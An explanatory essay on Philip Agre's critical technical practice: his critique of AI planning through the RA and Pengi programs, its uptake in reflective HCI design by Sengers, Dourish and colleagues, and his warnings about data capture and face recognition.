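# Philip Agre's critical technical practice and its influence on human-computer interaction and critics of AI

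## What Agre proposed and how AI researchers received it, 1987–1997

Philip Agre is an American computer scientist who became a social scientist. He earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988. By 1997 he worked in a communication department at the University of California, San Diego, and wrote about the social aspects of computing, including privacy. In his 1997 book, *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre defines his term "critical technical practice" as technical work in which "critical reflection upon the practice is part of the practice itself". People who build systems this way also examine their field's assumptions and vocabulary, and the history of both, and use what they find to change what they build. Agre meant the idea for AI, where it had little effect. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people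 use computers, later took it up, and critics of machine learning now cite it.

### The planning theory

Agre's complaint began with the theory of action that most AI researchers assumed in the 1980s, in which an agent builds a symbolic plan and then executes it. They called the whole process "planning". Agre traces the idea to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, which described a Plan as "essentially the same as a program for a computer". The book also used the word for a rough sketch of what to do, and it explained all orderly human behavior by Plans. AI researchers mostly kept the first sense, the computer program. In their systems, a planner takes a description of the situation and a goal, and works out a sequence of elementary actions that leads from the situation to the goal. A much simpler component, the executive, then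 steps through the sequence.

In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and David Chapman, his fellow student at MIT and closest collaborator, gave four reasons to doubt this picture. First, the search for a correct plan becomes intractable as the description of the world becomes more realistic. Second, events upset plans. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find a door closed, or may pass another pen on a desk, and an executive that only checks for failures will miss that pen. Third, a stupid executive needs every detail in advance. Fourth, a plan that mentions block A is useless until something identifies which object on the table is block A. This is easy if every object carries a bar code, but often hard with airport luggage or parked cars.

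Agre believed that daily life is mostly routine, that people continually decide anew what to do now, and that the order in their behaviour comes largely from how they interact with familiar surroundings. He thought people do use plans, but in the way they use directions. For example, one sentence of directions got three strangers from his flat to the subway, even though it didn't mention a fence, a parking lot or the lack of a sign on one of the streets.

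Many years later, Chapman gave a more everyday example, which Marick recorded in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*. In a student household with mismatched china, the good bowls end up near the top of the stack, although nobody sorts them or plans to. Someone takes a decent bowl from near the top, eats cereal from it, washes it and puts it back on top, so the bad ones stay underneath. If a party scrambles the stack, the order returns after enough breakfasts.

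In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recounts that for a couple of years he wrote down episodes from his own day in as much detail as he could remember. He recorded, for example, that silverware slid toward the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. He called this a "hassle", meaning a small trouble that recurs within a routine. After writing up one hassle, he began to notice others like it elsewhere, and the details led him to questions he had not been looking for.

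### RA and Pengi

A dissertation in AI needed a working program. Agre built his first, RA (for "running arguments"), in 1984 and 1985, and *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre 1988) traces its operation step by step. RA moved a simulated hand in a "blocks world", a standard AI test scene with a table and some lettered blocks. Its rules, perhaps forty pages of code, proposed moves and objections to moves, and the hand made the moves that survived the objections. In effect, the program repeated the whole argument at every tick of its clock. Rerunning every rule would have taken about five minutes a tick, so the program stored the result of each rule as a logic gate. When the same conditions came up again, the gates produced the result without running the rule.

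Agre gave RA the task of putting block B on block C. On the first tick 229 rules ran, and the hand moved down and to the left. Eight ran on the second tick and none on the next three, since nothing relevant had changed. On the sixth the hand touched B, which removed the reason for going down; 89 rules ran and the hand grasped the block. The hand then moved B toward C, and on the eleventh tick B bumped into C's side. A rule against pushing the block that B was supposed to land on now cancelled the leftward move, but nothing cancelled the upward one, so B slid up the side of C until it was clear. The rule then no longer applied, so the hand moved left again and B landed on C. The rules broke the goal into subgoals, much as a planner would, but RA redid this reasoning at every tick and never followed a stored list of steps.

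When RA ran the same task a second time, it needed only one rule. Agre then renamed the blocks and asked it to put F on G in an otherwise identical scene, and RA had to run 159 rules before the hand began to move. The program had tied its stored reasoning to particular names, as if a person had to work out how to use a doorknob again for every door.

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program, written mostly by Chapman, that did not use a name for each individual object. It played a copy of the arcade game Pengo, in which a penguin and some bees move among ice cubes. Bees kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking a cube into it, and the penguin can only kick cubes at bees. Because the bees turn partly at random, a plan of several steps soon goes out of date. Pengi used categories such as "the bee I am attacking", which could pick out one bee now and a different one a second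 later, so the same circuitry served for both. A conventional program would have labelled the bees BEE-34, BEE-35 and so on and kept a model of the whole board up to date. Agre and Chapman took the word "deictic" from linguistics to describe representations like Pengi's, which depend on where the agent is and what it is trying to do.

The program had two parts. A simulated visual system could put a few markers on things and keep them there as the things moved. A central system of logic gates, with no memory at all, turned the visual system's reports into joystick moves. The thesis describes an attack on a bee roughly like this:

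1. One marker stays on the penguin while another hops among the moving things nearby. If it lands on a bee closer than the current target, the target marker jumps to that bee.
2. A further marker tries the ice cubes near the penguin. A cube will do if the way from it to the bee is clear, if it is not already sliding, and if the bee is not both closer to it than the penguin and heading for it.
3. If the penguin is out of line with the cube, it moves into line.
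4. If it is in line, it moves toward the cube.
5. If it is next to the cube, it kicks.

The numbering is for the reader. Pengi had no step counter and kept checking the conditions for all of these moves, so it stopped attacking if the bee flew off.

Pengi's best trick shows more clearly how the program differed from a planner. When no cube lined up with a bee, the penguin could kick one cube against another so that the first stopped in line with the bee, then go round and kick it again. A planner would produce a four-step plan for this, and its executive would make the final kick because it had reached step four. Pengi made the kick because a cube and a bee were in line at that moment with a clear path between them, regardless of how the cube had got there.

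Agre judged Pengi a little better at the game than himself, which meant that it won from time to time. Chapman told Marick that it tracked moving objects better than people can but played much worse than a reasonably competent person, and that he and Agre dropped it before it had many tactics. Pengi does show, for one video game, that a machine that stores no plan can produce goal-directed behaviour of some complexity. Agre granted that it proved nothing about making breakfast.

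### Why a better program could not settle the argument

People who saw Pengi often asked whether its network of gates was itself a plan. Agre replied that it could be called one, but only by stretching the word until it was nearly useless. In his 1997 essay, he developed this exchange into a theory of why AI was so hard to criticise.

Agre argues that AI researchers need words like "planning" to have both an everyday meaning and a formal one. A program that plans a shopping trip is impressive because everybody knows what planning a shopping trip is, and it counts as research because "plan" is also defined in terms of data structures and algorithms. When researchers turn to human behaviour, they use the word so broadly that any purposeful conduct counts as planning, so no evidence could show that people don't plan. A critic who says that people do not live by planning is rejecting the narrow,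 formal theory, but researchers take the critic to deny that anything in the mind gives order to behaviour, which sounds to them like behaviourism or nonsense.

A planning researcher could say that the household with the bowls has a goal (good bowls within reach) and a procedure (return clean bowls to the top) that it executes daily. That description fits, but it would fit almost anything, and it credits the household with a purpose that nobody in it had.

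Agre's colleagues usually answered such complaints by saying that anyone with a better idea should build a system that beat theirs. Agre agreed that building things is a way to learn about the world. But he objected that any new system would be described in the old vocabulary, as something that has knowledge and executes plans, and so would count as nothing new. Dissenters therefore had to express their disagreement in the terms they were disputing. He added that AI researchers made claims about knowledge and learning as scientists would, but responded to criticism like engineers, by comparing performance. If every paper had to present a working system, much sound criticism would go unpublished.

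Agre had an interest in making this argument, since his own program had failed to win people over, and the published record supports it only in part. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) attacked the idea that an agent could look up the right action for every situation in a table, a "universal plan". He listed Agre and Chapman among those who would settle for an approximation to such a plan. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) protested that Pengi involved no plans of any sort. This much fits the relabelling that Agre describes. But Ginsberg also objected on technical grounds that the table must grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, and Chapman gave a technical answer. He argued that real situations have a structure that a designer can exploit, and that Pengi's markers carry some memory from one moment to the next. In one day he wrote a program with 152 gates in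 its central system that could copy any stack of blocks, and he showed it working among 45 blocks, which allow about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, also understood this style of research well enough to contest it at length, although they took it to hold that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity, a stronger claim than Agre made. They worked at Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers Agre had named as the main exception to his rule. Agre and Chapman admitted that their papers were so brief that at least one colleague misread them as saying that Pengi took no account of the future. "Unintelligible" therefore seems too strong a word to describe how the field as a whole received the work. It may fit everyday conversation in the laboratory, for which Agre's memory is the main evidence.

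### From revolution to impasse

The essay gives four reasons why alternatives are hard to create. First, people inside a field can't see much of what it assumes, even in the way its papers draw diagrams. Second, it takes a lot of work to turn an intuition about daily life into a new technique. Third, a new technique sounds old because people can stretch the existing vocabulary to describe it. Agre and Terry Winograd, another dissident from AI, said this about each other's work in print. Fourth, a useful system needs many techniques, and the standard ones push the new idea back toward the usual way of doing things.

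Agre's best evidence is that his own programs failed to escape the assumptions he criticized. Both RA and Pengi viewed their worlds from directly above, as if the agent were infinitely far away and only a cartoon hand or penguin were in the scene. In RA, the blocks were labeled with their names, so the program's symbols were conveniently part of the world. Pengi's case was subtler because it had no body and no particular location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time, and the erratic bees gave it few stable patterns to rely on. It could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen, much as RA had kept track of blocks by name. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clean alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

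Agre had once believed in a revolution in which AI would replace its core metaphor, thinking as computation inside a head, with one of routine interaction with a familiar world, and everything else would follow. By 1997 he thought this impossible, because a person trained in AI can no more shed its habits than decide to stop being American. He proposed learning from breakdowns instead. A recurring technical difficulty, or impasse, may be a symptom of a mistaken assumption. The critic works out what trouble a doubtful assumption should cause, then looks for that trouble in the technical work. Finding it prompts a new diagnosis and a fresh start, which eventually leads to another impasse. If the critic doesn't find it, vague wording, notation or the design of the experiments may have hidden it. HCI researchers later condensed the method into four moves.

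Agre's own work fits the pattern. RA's trouble with renamed blocks led him to question how it identified things. He made a fresh start with Pengi, whose difficulty keeping track of objects became the next impasse. It is harder to say whether the method works for others, because Agre accepts that some difficulties are superficial and will pass but offers no test for telling them from the deep ones.

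Agre wrote that a critical technical practice requires a split identity, with one foot in the craft of design and the other in critique. He had tried each alone. As a student he could at first read philosophy only as the specification of a mechanism, until he stopped translating it into technical terms and began learning its language as it stood. Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, which was structured enough for a technically minded reader, later helped him see AI's ideas from outside. He then pressed Heidegger's philosophy on colleagues who did not want it, which caused a good deal of bad will. He came to recommend that practitioners keep talking with people whose assumptions seem wrong, and judge a project by how rigorously its researchers struggle with its difficulties. They would also need careers and colleagues that could tolerate this unusual combination. In the preface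 to his book, Agre conceded that no such community yet existed and predicted that his mixture of technical and critical writing would satisfy nobody. He thought the path was probably no longer his own, though *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) shows that he was still publishing formal AI research that year.

### What the field kept

Other researchers cited the Pengi paper widely. Rodney Brooks at MIT and several others were working on similar problems, and by 1997 the study of agents in continual interaction with their surroundings was an established approach within AI. Much of this work was called "reactive planning", a phrase Agre and Chapman had rejected in 1988 as "a contradiction in terms". A year later Chapman complained that people commonly mistook Pengi for a reactive system. He objected even more to hybrids that joined a reactive component to a classical planner, which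 he thought combined the worst features of both. Such hybrids left the theory of planning unchanged. The philosophical critique was less successful. Agre and Chapman spent several years trying to provoke critical reflection in papers and talks, but by Agre's account they caused controversy without founding a school.

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (at times DARPA), paid for much of American AI, including the MIT laboratory, and had its own interest in unpredictable worlds. *What are plans for?* grew out of two position papers for the agency's planning workshop at Santa Cruz in October 1987. Swartout, in *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, reports on a panel there that discussed military and medical systems, where nobody can know the exact state of the world. The panel accepted this difficulty, which Agre and Chapman stressed, but drew the opposite conclusion, that systems should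 keep planning and use probability and decision analysis to compare the candidate plans.

Agre did not take the citations as vindication. He wrote that the paper was popular partly because it happened to coincide with a shift in military strategy toward autonomous battlefield robots. He wondered whether that shift had influenced two students who believed they were working alone, whether both had followed some trend already present in AI, and whether it explained why the laboratory put up with them for so long. He said he could not know, but he did know that a foundation set up to support military research, and later ARPA, had paid his salary during the months he spent reading phenomenology and literary theory.

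## How Sengers, Dourish and others made it a way of designing, 1999–2015

Phoebe Sengers came to critical technical practice as an AI researcher. For her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, she built agents, programs that act on their own in a simulated world somewhat as an animal would. In *Practices for a Machine Culture*, Sengers (1999) describes a recurring problem in which agents acted less coherently as designers combined more separately built behaviours. She blamed a habit of dividing behaviour into independent units, which she thought AI had inherited from industrial culture. She proposed treating an agent as something its maker communicates to an audience. Her program, the Expressivator, joined separate behaviours into narrative sequences so that people watching could understand what the agent was doing.

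This follows Agre's pattern of impasse, diagnosis and fresh start. Sengers thought Agre had done more than anyone else in AI to combine criticism with technical work. She reduced his method to three steps: find a metaphor that underlies a technical subfield, think of its opposite, and build technology on that opposite.

Sengers was hopeful about AI, and wrote that critical technical practices "seemed to have moved into the mainstream" at a 1999 symposium on narrative. But she had edited the symposium's papers with the AI researcher and artist Michael Mateas, so the people there were hardly typical of the field. In the same article, she admitted that researchers generally did such work "under-the-table" and would probably need their own workshops and journals. She also pointed to HCI as the part of computer science where researchers already looked closely at the people around the machine,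 though she complained that its existence gave other computer scientists a reason not to.

In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, Sengers (2004) criticized her own agents because she had fixed their stories in advance and left the audience little room for interpretation. She also observed that replacing "agent" with "computational system" in her principles yielded what HCI practitioners had known all along.

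### What Dourish took from Agre

Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who moved from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto to the University of California, Irvine, reached similar conclusions in a different way. In *Where The Action Is*, Dourish (2001) argues that people create meaning as they use a system, so designers should not try to fix its meaning beforehand. He calls this "embodied interaction" and draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. On this view, philosophers came to picture reason as disembodied because they looked at the rare moments when a problem needs solving and ignored the rest of everyday life. Agre had made almost the same complaint about planning, and he endorsed the book.

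The resemblance does not show that Dourish got the idea from Agre, since the two men had sources in common. In *Embodied Interaction*, an article from late 1999, Dourish credits the critique of planning to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Her 1987 study of people struggling with machines used ethnomethodology, which examines the everyday methods by which people make their actions understandable to one another. Agre had gone to Suchman too, and she and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had started him reading Heidegger and the founder of ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel. When Dourish looked back at his book more than ten years later, in *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be*, he did not mention Agre and described the book as leading readers back to ethnomethodology and to existing research on cooperative work.

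Dourish did acknowledge a debt to Agre's method. According to Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015), he cites critical technical practice near the start of the book as a major inspiration. Agre most likely gave him an example of using philosophy to rebuild the foundations of a technical field. There is little sign that Dourish took any technique from Pengi.

Dourish's 1999 article describes work of this kind that he did with Graham Button. Programmers routinely hide the workings of a component behind a simple "abstraction". Dourish and Button contrasted this with a sociological account of everyday life, in which people act so that others can see what they are doing and respond. Because an abstraction hides activity that users might need to see, they proposed a version that let users inspect selected parts of that activity.

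Like Agre, Dourish was disappointed by how people read his work. He had meant all interaction to count as embodied, including using a mouse and keyboard at a desk. Many readers took "embodied interaction" to mean tangible computing, in which people handle physical objects linked to a computer. He found this perhaps the most frustrating part of the book's reception. These readers reduced an argument about the whole field to a label for one kind of system, much as AI researchers had classified Pengi as "reactive planning".

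Dourish and Sengers, with two colleagues, then organised a workshop called "Reflective HCI: Towards a Critical Technical Practice" at CHI, the main HCI conference, in Vienna in April 2004. Mateas (2003) announced it in a blog post, *Reflective HCI Workshop*, and quoted a passage from Agre's book saying that the practice must accept that its inquiry "places all of its concepts and methods at risk". In one of the position papers, *Usable Reflexivity*, Blythe and Light (2004) pointed out that HCI projects succeed partly by feeding into commercial products, and that industry understands a "better" product as one that performs better. Agre had not faced this pressure in the same form.

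Sengers, McCarthy and Dourish (2006) ran a second workshop in Montréal, and their abstract, *Reflective HCI*, stated the aim of developing a systematic research agenda. By 2007 Dourish was describing reflective HCI as an approach in which cultural assumptions and values matter as much as the usual measures of usability (quoted in Nova, 2008, *Paul Dourish on reflective HCI*).

### Reflective design

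In *Reflective Design* (2005), the fullest statement of the approach, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues at Cornell University argue that designers build values into technology and people absorb values from it, often without either group noticing. By "reflection" they mean bringing such things into awareness so that people can choose whether to accept them. The idea comes from critical theory, a tradition that includes Marxism and feminism. It holds that social forces shape how people see a situation before they begin to reason about it, so careful reasoning alone will not reveal those forces. The paper therefore makes reflection itself a goal of design.

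It condenses Agre's method into four moves, which researchers in explainable AI later reused:

1. Identify the core metaphors of the field.
2. Notice what those metaphors leave at the margin.
3. Invert the metaphors, so that the margin moves to the centre.
4. Build a technology that embodies the alternative.

In the planning dispute, the metaphor was abstract cognition, the margin was everyday activity, and the alternative was Pengi. The vocabulary comes from Agre, whose chapter on metaphor has a section on "Centers and margins". The summary leaves out Agre's expectation that each new system would meet a further impasse. Sengers and colleagues recover part of this when they discuss limits, admitting that reflective design has margins too and that inverting a metaphor often means doing something different from its plain opposite.

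They make three changes to Agre's practice. First, users as well as designers should reflect. Second, reflection need not wait for an impasse, because every design has a centre and a margin. Third, critical aims should count alongside technical ones, whereas they write that for Agre critical reflection was "a means to technical ends". Sengers had anticipated the third change in 2004, when she argued that a project could start from a philosophical problem just as well as from a technical one.

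The third claim fits Agre's procedure better than his purposes. He told researchers to work from technical difficulties and wanted philosophical criticism to prove its relevance in technical work. But in his 1997 essay he also wrote that critical analysis "legitimizes moral and ethical discussion". He treated the philosophical critique that accompanied his programs as a contribution in its own right, and ended the essay by asking what a technical field contributes to society. Sengers and colleagues cite only his book. The second change is also smaller than it looks, since Agre let a critic begin with a doubtful assumption and predict the trouble it ought to cause. The first change is the real departure, because Agre wrote for people who build systems and gave their users no part in the method.

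Dropping the impasse removes a check on the critic, a problem that Sengers and colleagues partly acknowledge. In Agre's scheme, the critic can turn out to be wrong, because the technical work may not run into the predicted trouble. Without that check, a designer can find a margin in any product and needs some other reason to think it matters. Sengers and colleagues concede that their strategies give little guidance on which of several possible designs is better. They also want users to reinterpret a system freely, which makes it hard to say when a system has failed.

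Sengers and colleagues hoped to supply what was missing by borrowing from neighbouring approaches. Participatory design brings future users into the work, as when Scandinavian researchers developed a newspaper layout tool with a graphic workers' union. But users and designers may share assumptions that neither examines. In value-sensitive design, designers consider which human values a system serves. This approach had led to a version of the Mozilla browser that notified users of cookies as they arrived. Its core values include justice and welfare, and Sengers and colleagues wanted to add reflection. Critical design provokes people with strange objects, such as the Dawn Chorus, a proposed bird feeder that would train wild birds to sing its owner's favourite songs. But people may miss the irony and dismiss the object, or even approve of it. Ludic design, which invites people to play, seemed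 gentler. In a Dutch housing project with a reputation for crime, designers installed benches that displayed slogans by elderly residents, and the residents came to like them.

### The museum guide and the one-bit message

The first of the paper's two cases is about handheld guides for art museums. Designers of such guides usually tried to "optimise" a visit by delivering the right information at the right time. This approach treats a visit as a transfer of knowledge from experts to novices and leaves the company of other people and the mood of the place at the margin.

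The Cornell group first added a way for visitors to leave comments. Few used it, and a common explanation was "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Visitors pictured a museum the same way its designers did, so inviting them to speak was not enough to change what they did. The group then looked for something visitors already did without thinking of it as expression, and settled on choosing which objects to look at. Each visitor designed a small digital imprint, which the guide left with every object the visitor selected. Later visitors could ask "Who else visited this object?" and see the imprints. One person found an object with a single earlier visitor and wondered whether the two of them were kindred spirits.

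The failed comment channel is the more informative result, because it contradicted what the designers expected and revealed an assumption they had not known visitors shared. It also counts somewhat against the claim that reflective design needs no impasse. Sengers and colleagues say that Agre's method would never have produced this project, since existing guides delivered information reasonably well. That is true of how the project began, but the project changed direction when something the group had built did not work. The imprints show that designers can give other visitors the same prominence as facts about the art. The paper does not report how many people thought differently about museums afterwards, and one appealing remark is not enough to estimate that.

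The second case was a project led by Joseph "Jofish" Kaye that began with his and his collaborators' own long-distance relationships. Communication devices usually become more valuable as more people own them. Kaye's group asked what a device for exactly two people would be like, and whether it could convey intimacy with a single bit of information. After interviewing couples, they made the Virtual Intimate Object, a small circle in the taskbar of a Windows computer. When one partner clicked it, the other's circle turned bright red. The colour faded quickly at first and then slowly, and vanished after twelve hours unless the partner clicked again.

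Five long-distance couples tried the object and filled in a logbook every day. They rated it from 1 to 7 for how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting it was, and then chose two measures of their own. One person chose "driving us apart" and gave it a 4. A 4 would be uninformative in an ordinary survey, but the researchers read the choice of measure as a polite way to express doubt. The logbook also asked participants what they would name the researchers, and the answers included "Intimacy Dream Team" and "Mysterious Watchers". Another participant accused the researchers of spreading dependence on computers.

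Server records showed that at least some of the couples used the software heavily, so they evidently found a single bit worth sending. Participants also used the logbooks to suggest practical changes, such as adding sound and a choice of colours. Five couples are too few to show how most couples would respond, and without a comparison group the trial cannot separate the effect of the circle from that of the logbook. People who answer questions about their relationship every day may well reflect on it without any software. The researchers regarded the logbook as part of the experience and said they still needed to study its effect separately. They also took the participants' scepticism as a sign of success, but if both scepticism and enthusiasm count in a design's favour, it is unclear what result would count against it.

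### The double bind

Ten years later Sengers returned to the problem of evaluation with Vera Khovanskaya and Eric Baumer. They re-examined three projects that at least one of them had worked on, and described difficulties that had not fitted into the published accounts.

The first was a tool that analysed the language of political blogs and news sites to draw attention to "framing", the way word choice presents an issue from one perspective. Regular readers of political news used it for at least eight weeks during the 2012 US election campaign. The researchers did not tell them at first that its main purpose was reflection on framing, for fear of influencing their answers. Some participants did reflect in the intended way, but more often people used the tool as a bias detector, to separate slanted reporting from straight facts. According to the theory behind the tool, no fact comes without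 a frame, so these participants were assuming a distinction that the designers wanted them to question.

The second project was about personal informatics, software that records people's behaviour, usually so that they can improve it. The researchers collected participants' web-browsing data and displayed it in odd ways, including deliberate malfunctions, hoping people would wonder how such systems gather and present data. They advertised a study of unexpected ways to visualise personal information and did not mention their critical aims. Participants noticed the strangeness, and some voiced doubts about self-tracking, yet some of the same people imagined using the tool to improve their browsing habits. The interviewers were tempted to explain themselves but held back during the formal interview. They had a franker conversation with participants afterwards, once they had begun to explain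 the study's goals.

The third project, at a farmers' market, went wrong more publicly. The researchers put up posters of provocative design proposals and left pens and sticky notes for comments. One proposal, a response to diary entries about stress and crowding, showed ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to keep shoppers moving efficiently. The posters carried no university name, and some visitors took them for real plans and complained to the market's managers. The managers demanded a disclaimer and later declined any more "surveys". The complaints might count as a finding, since they suggest that people valued the market as a gathering place more than they wanted it to be efficient. But these visitors had missed the irony, a danger of critical design that the 2005 paper had pointed out, and the researchers lost their relationship with the managers as a result.

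Khovanskaya and colleagues call the common difficulty a double bind. HCI researchers expect evidence that the system itself had the claimed effect. If those running a study explain framing to participants, any reflection that follows may come from the explanation or from a wish to please. If they say nothing, participants lack the ideas they need for reflection and fall back on familiar uses. Agre's colleagues had demanded a working program before they would listen to criticism. HCI researchers similarly demand an evaluation with users, and this demand affects how researchers treat the people they study.

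A study with one group of participants does face this bind, but a comparison group would ease it. Researchers could explain framing to everyone and give the tool to only half. Khovanskaya and colleagues note that critical projects rarely use control groups, and many researchers who do such work distrust the experimental tradition behind control groups. An explanation would not always be enough, since participants in earlier laboratory and focus-group studies often took framing to mean spin or bias even though the researchers had mentioned it openly. For a future version of the news study, the paper suggests telling participants about framing and then examining how they use the idea with the tool, instead of asking whether the tool alone makes them reflect.

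Despite these troubles, Khovanskaya and colleagues consider HCI more receptive than AI was to Agre, mainly because HCI has an established community of researchers trained in critical approaches. A paper with an unusual method therefore does not depend entirely on mainstream reviewers. Some of these researchers came from the arts, design or the philosophy of technology and were not influenced by Agre. Boehner, David and colleagues (2005), in *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design*, had already argued that HCI suited the practice because the field was interdisciplinary and its researchers tended to reflect on their own work. Members of this community wrote both papers and had reason to think well of it, but the workshops and the variety of projects support their view.

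HCI can still absorb a criticism without changing. Khovanskaya and colleagues cite cultural probes, the playful, open-ended tasks that the designer Bill Gaver and his collaborators used to learn about people's lives. Gaver's group meant the probes to undermine claims to objectivity, but other HCI researchers soon "improved" them into a more conventional way of collecting data.

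## Agre's warnings about data collection and the 2021 Washington Post profile

By the time HCI researchers took up his method, Agre was writing mainly about privacy and the Internet. This work reached a general audience in August 2021, when the *Washington Post* published Reed Albergotti's profile of him, some years after he had withdrawn from public life. The headline, which the librarian Karen Coyle quoted on her blog, was about how Agre had "predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago" and why no one had listened.

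Albergotti credited Agre with foreseeing in 1994 that many organisations would collect data about everything in society, and that people would willingly give up information about their most personal fears and desires. He also credited Agre with predicting that authoritarian governments would misuse face recognition, that people would be unable to resist skilful disinformation, and that AI would serve dark purposes unless it came under moral and philosophical scrutiny. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner who had edited a book with Agre in the 1990s, told Albergotti that the world was living with the results of ignoring people like Agre. In *Who Was / Is Philip Agre?*, Lorinczi, who had read the profile, interpreted Agre as predicting that "computers—specifically AI" would overturn nearly everything people understood about privacy.

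Some of the profile's details are imprecise. Agre's 1994 paper was 27 years old when the profile came out, and his essay on face recognition was 20. Albergotti also placed Agre at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1994, but he was then at San Diego and didn't move to Los Angeles until the late 1990s.

### Surveillance and capture

Agre's 1994 paper *Surveillance and capture* compares two models of privacy. The surveillance model comes from experience of secret police and uses visual metaphors, such as Big Brother watching. Under this model, a central authority, usually the state, secretly watches people without changing what they do. The capture model uses metaphors of language. Organisations of all kinds break an activity into parts, define its units and rules, and reorganise it so that computers can record it as it happens. A single system can fit both models. Agre worried that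 people who compared every new system with Orwell's would dismiss real dangers because those dangers were less horrific.

In *Changing Places* (2001), Agre restated the capture model as five stages and used a lending library as an example:

1. **Analysis.** A systems analyst studies lending and reduces it to a few kinds of thing (patrons and books) and a few actions (checking a book out, returning it, declaring it missing).
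2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a "grammar", a formal set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of these actions.
3. **Imposition.** The library gets people to follow the grammar. For example, a theft detector and a guard near the door stop anyone from leaving with a book that they haven't checked out.
4. **Instrumentation.** Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at each transaction, so the computer can follow what happens.
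5. **Elaboration.** The records accumulate, and people find new uses for them, good and bad, such as marketing, giving advice, evaluating performance and surveillance.

The third stage separates capture from surveillance. A hidden camera could film people taking books off the shelves without changing what they did. The lending system needs a desk, a guarded door and a rule, and it turns borrowing into a definite event that happens at the scanner. If someone spends the afternoon reading a book in an armchair and then puts it back, the system does not record it.

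Agre thought that capture burdened people even when nobody misused the data. People have to swipe cards, fill in forms and describe their work in a fixed vocabulary. They may resist, or enter the data carelessly. A system that imposes more structure on its users can do more for them, but the structure takes effort to maintain. Agre's example was software that records the reasons behind engineers' design decisions. If engineers have to enter those reasons in very small units, the data entry slows down the design work.

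He had made a similar point in July 1994 in *The Network Observer*, a newsletter he edited, which Elon University quotes in its database of early predictions about the Internet. By then, trucking companies could track their trucks by wireless, and warehouses could track their stock by bar code. Agre expected it would be hard to get such help from computers without threatening privacy. He looked for alternatives in Scandinavian participatory design and in the Internet itself, where computers gave a community a way to communicate and let people interpret the formal structures flexibly.

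### The connection with his criticism of AI

Agre had encountered the same problem in his planning research. A planning program needs a world of separate, named objects and actions with clear beginnings and ends. Kitchens are not like that, and AI researchers coped by stretching the meaning of "planning". A systems analyst can instead change the kitchen to fit the program. The library's bar codes attach a name to each book, as RA's blocks had from the start.

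Formal descriptions in AI changed how researchers saw everyday activities such as making breakfast, but not how people carried them out. In a library or a hospital, a formal description changes what people do. Agre's 1997 essay mentions hospital workers who have to encode their dealings with patients for an automated record system. According to Elon University, he wrote in the newsletter that people increasingly met "compound entities", made up of a physical object or activity and the "shadow" it casts inside a computer.

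A program that fails in an ordinary kitchen may do well in a warehouse that managers have rearranged to suit it, so its success there is poor evidence that people normally act by carrying out plans.

Agre's 2001 article applied the idea to devices meant to be aware of their context. A device that helps run a meeting has to know whether the meeting has started or people are still chatting, but the people in the room settle that among themselves as they go along. Agre thought designers had three unattractive options. They could record only simple things like temperature and whatever other software had already captured, impose a detailed grammar on the meeting, or guess from rough clues.

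One public display tracked the heads of passers-by and guessed that anyone who glanced at it was interested in the current topic. Wrong guesses did little harm, but users who wanted to control the display asked for clearer cues about how to do so. Agre expected guessing to cause trouble as soon as anything important depended on it.

### Face recognition

Agre's essay "Your Face Is Not a Bar Code" appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth* in 2001, according to the publication list in *Phil Agre's Home Page* (2005). Agre wrote it in response to police use of face recognition in Tampa, Florida. Police had scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl that January, and in June they added face recognition to 36 street cameras in the nightlife district of Ybor City. Brey (2004), in *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places*, describes how the system worked. The software compared passing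 faces with about 30,000 images of felons with active warrants, past sex offenders and missing children. It rated each resemblance from 1 to 10 and sounded an alarm at 8.5 or above. An officer then sent someone to stop the person.

Agre wanted the law to forbid such systems in public places. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center summarised the essay that September, it listed four of his reasons: the systems could track people's movements, their data could be combined with other biometric identifiers, they worked without effective notice or consent, and governments could use them to oppress citizens (EPIC 2001).

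In the essay, Agre also expected cheaper cameras, storage and computing to make face recognition much cheaper within two decades, even without major advances in the recognition software. He wrote that in twenty years the Chinese government would be able to track the public movements of everyone in the country. Ban the Cams (2019), a campaign site that reposted the essay's opening, dates its text to 2003, so the twenty years ended between 2021 and 2023.

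Supporters of the Tampa system answered such objections. Robert Buckhorn, a city councilman, said it was no different from a police officer walking around with a mug shot. But no officer can check every face in a crowd against 30,000 photographs. Visionics, which made the software, proposed safeguards instead of a ban: warning signs, a database restricted to known offenders, and the deletion of images that matched nobody. Brey doubted that rules could fully prevent "function creep", the spread of a technology to new purposes, which closely resembles Agre's fifth stage. Even so, he looked for conditions under which police could use the systems responsibly.

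The technology hardly worked at first. Gates reports in *The Tampa "Smart CCTV" Experiment* that the police gave it up in August 2003 because it had failed to identify a single wanted person. Agre's longer-range forecast has held up better. The German Marshall Fund's *On Facial Recognition, the U.S. Isn't China—Yet* describes high-tech surveillance of protesters in Hong Kong and the government's use of face recognition in Xinjiang. Both cases come close to what he feared, though neither shows that China can follow everyone everywhere.

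Face recognition fits the surveillance model better than the capture model. A library has to put a bar code on each book and get people to present the book at a desk, whereas face recognition requires no added label and no action from the passer-by. Agre's two best-known warnings, about capture and about face recognition, therefore describe different dangers, and the second is closer to the surveillance Orwell described.

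### How well the predictions hold up

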